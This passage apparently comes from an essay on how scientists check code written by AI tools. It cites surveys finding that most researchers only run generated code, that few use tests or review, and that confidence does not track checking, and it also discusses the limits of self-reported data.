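The groups in these cases checked their code much more thoroughly than most researchers seem to. In an analysis of 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey, over half of the researchers said they checked code AI had written for them by running it. Few used automated tests or had another person review the code, and respondents' confidence did not correspond to the checks they had used.

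Running the code is a sensible start, but the hospital-stay script runs without errors even with three of its four defects in place. The finding about confidence is more worrying, because if researchers who test their code are no more confident than those who only run it, a colleague can't use their confidence to judge whether the result is safe to build on. The colleague would do better to ask which checks they ran and what those checks would have caught.

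*More code, less validation* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 868 scientists who program. The number of lines of generated code they usually accepted at once best predicted how productive they felt with AI tools. Inexperienced programmers, and those who made little use of practices such as testing and code review, also tended to feel more productive. These are correlations, and some of the gains may be real, since help with syntax is more useful to beginners. But people who accept long passages at once also have more code to check. Most respondents preferred general chat tools such as ChatGPT, so habits may have changed as agents that run their own code have spread.

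Self-reports leave out the errors that respondents never noticed, which matter most here. They are also vague, since "I ran the code" could mean a glance at the output or a careful comparison with a case worked out by hand. Respondents may use automated tests without mentioning them in a written answer, so the low figures for testing probably understate its use somewhat, but people also tend to describe their habits favourably. Researchers could get a firmer estimate by collecting the code along with its author's account of how it was checked, then having specialists look for errors in a random sample.
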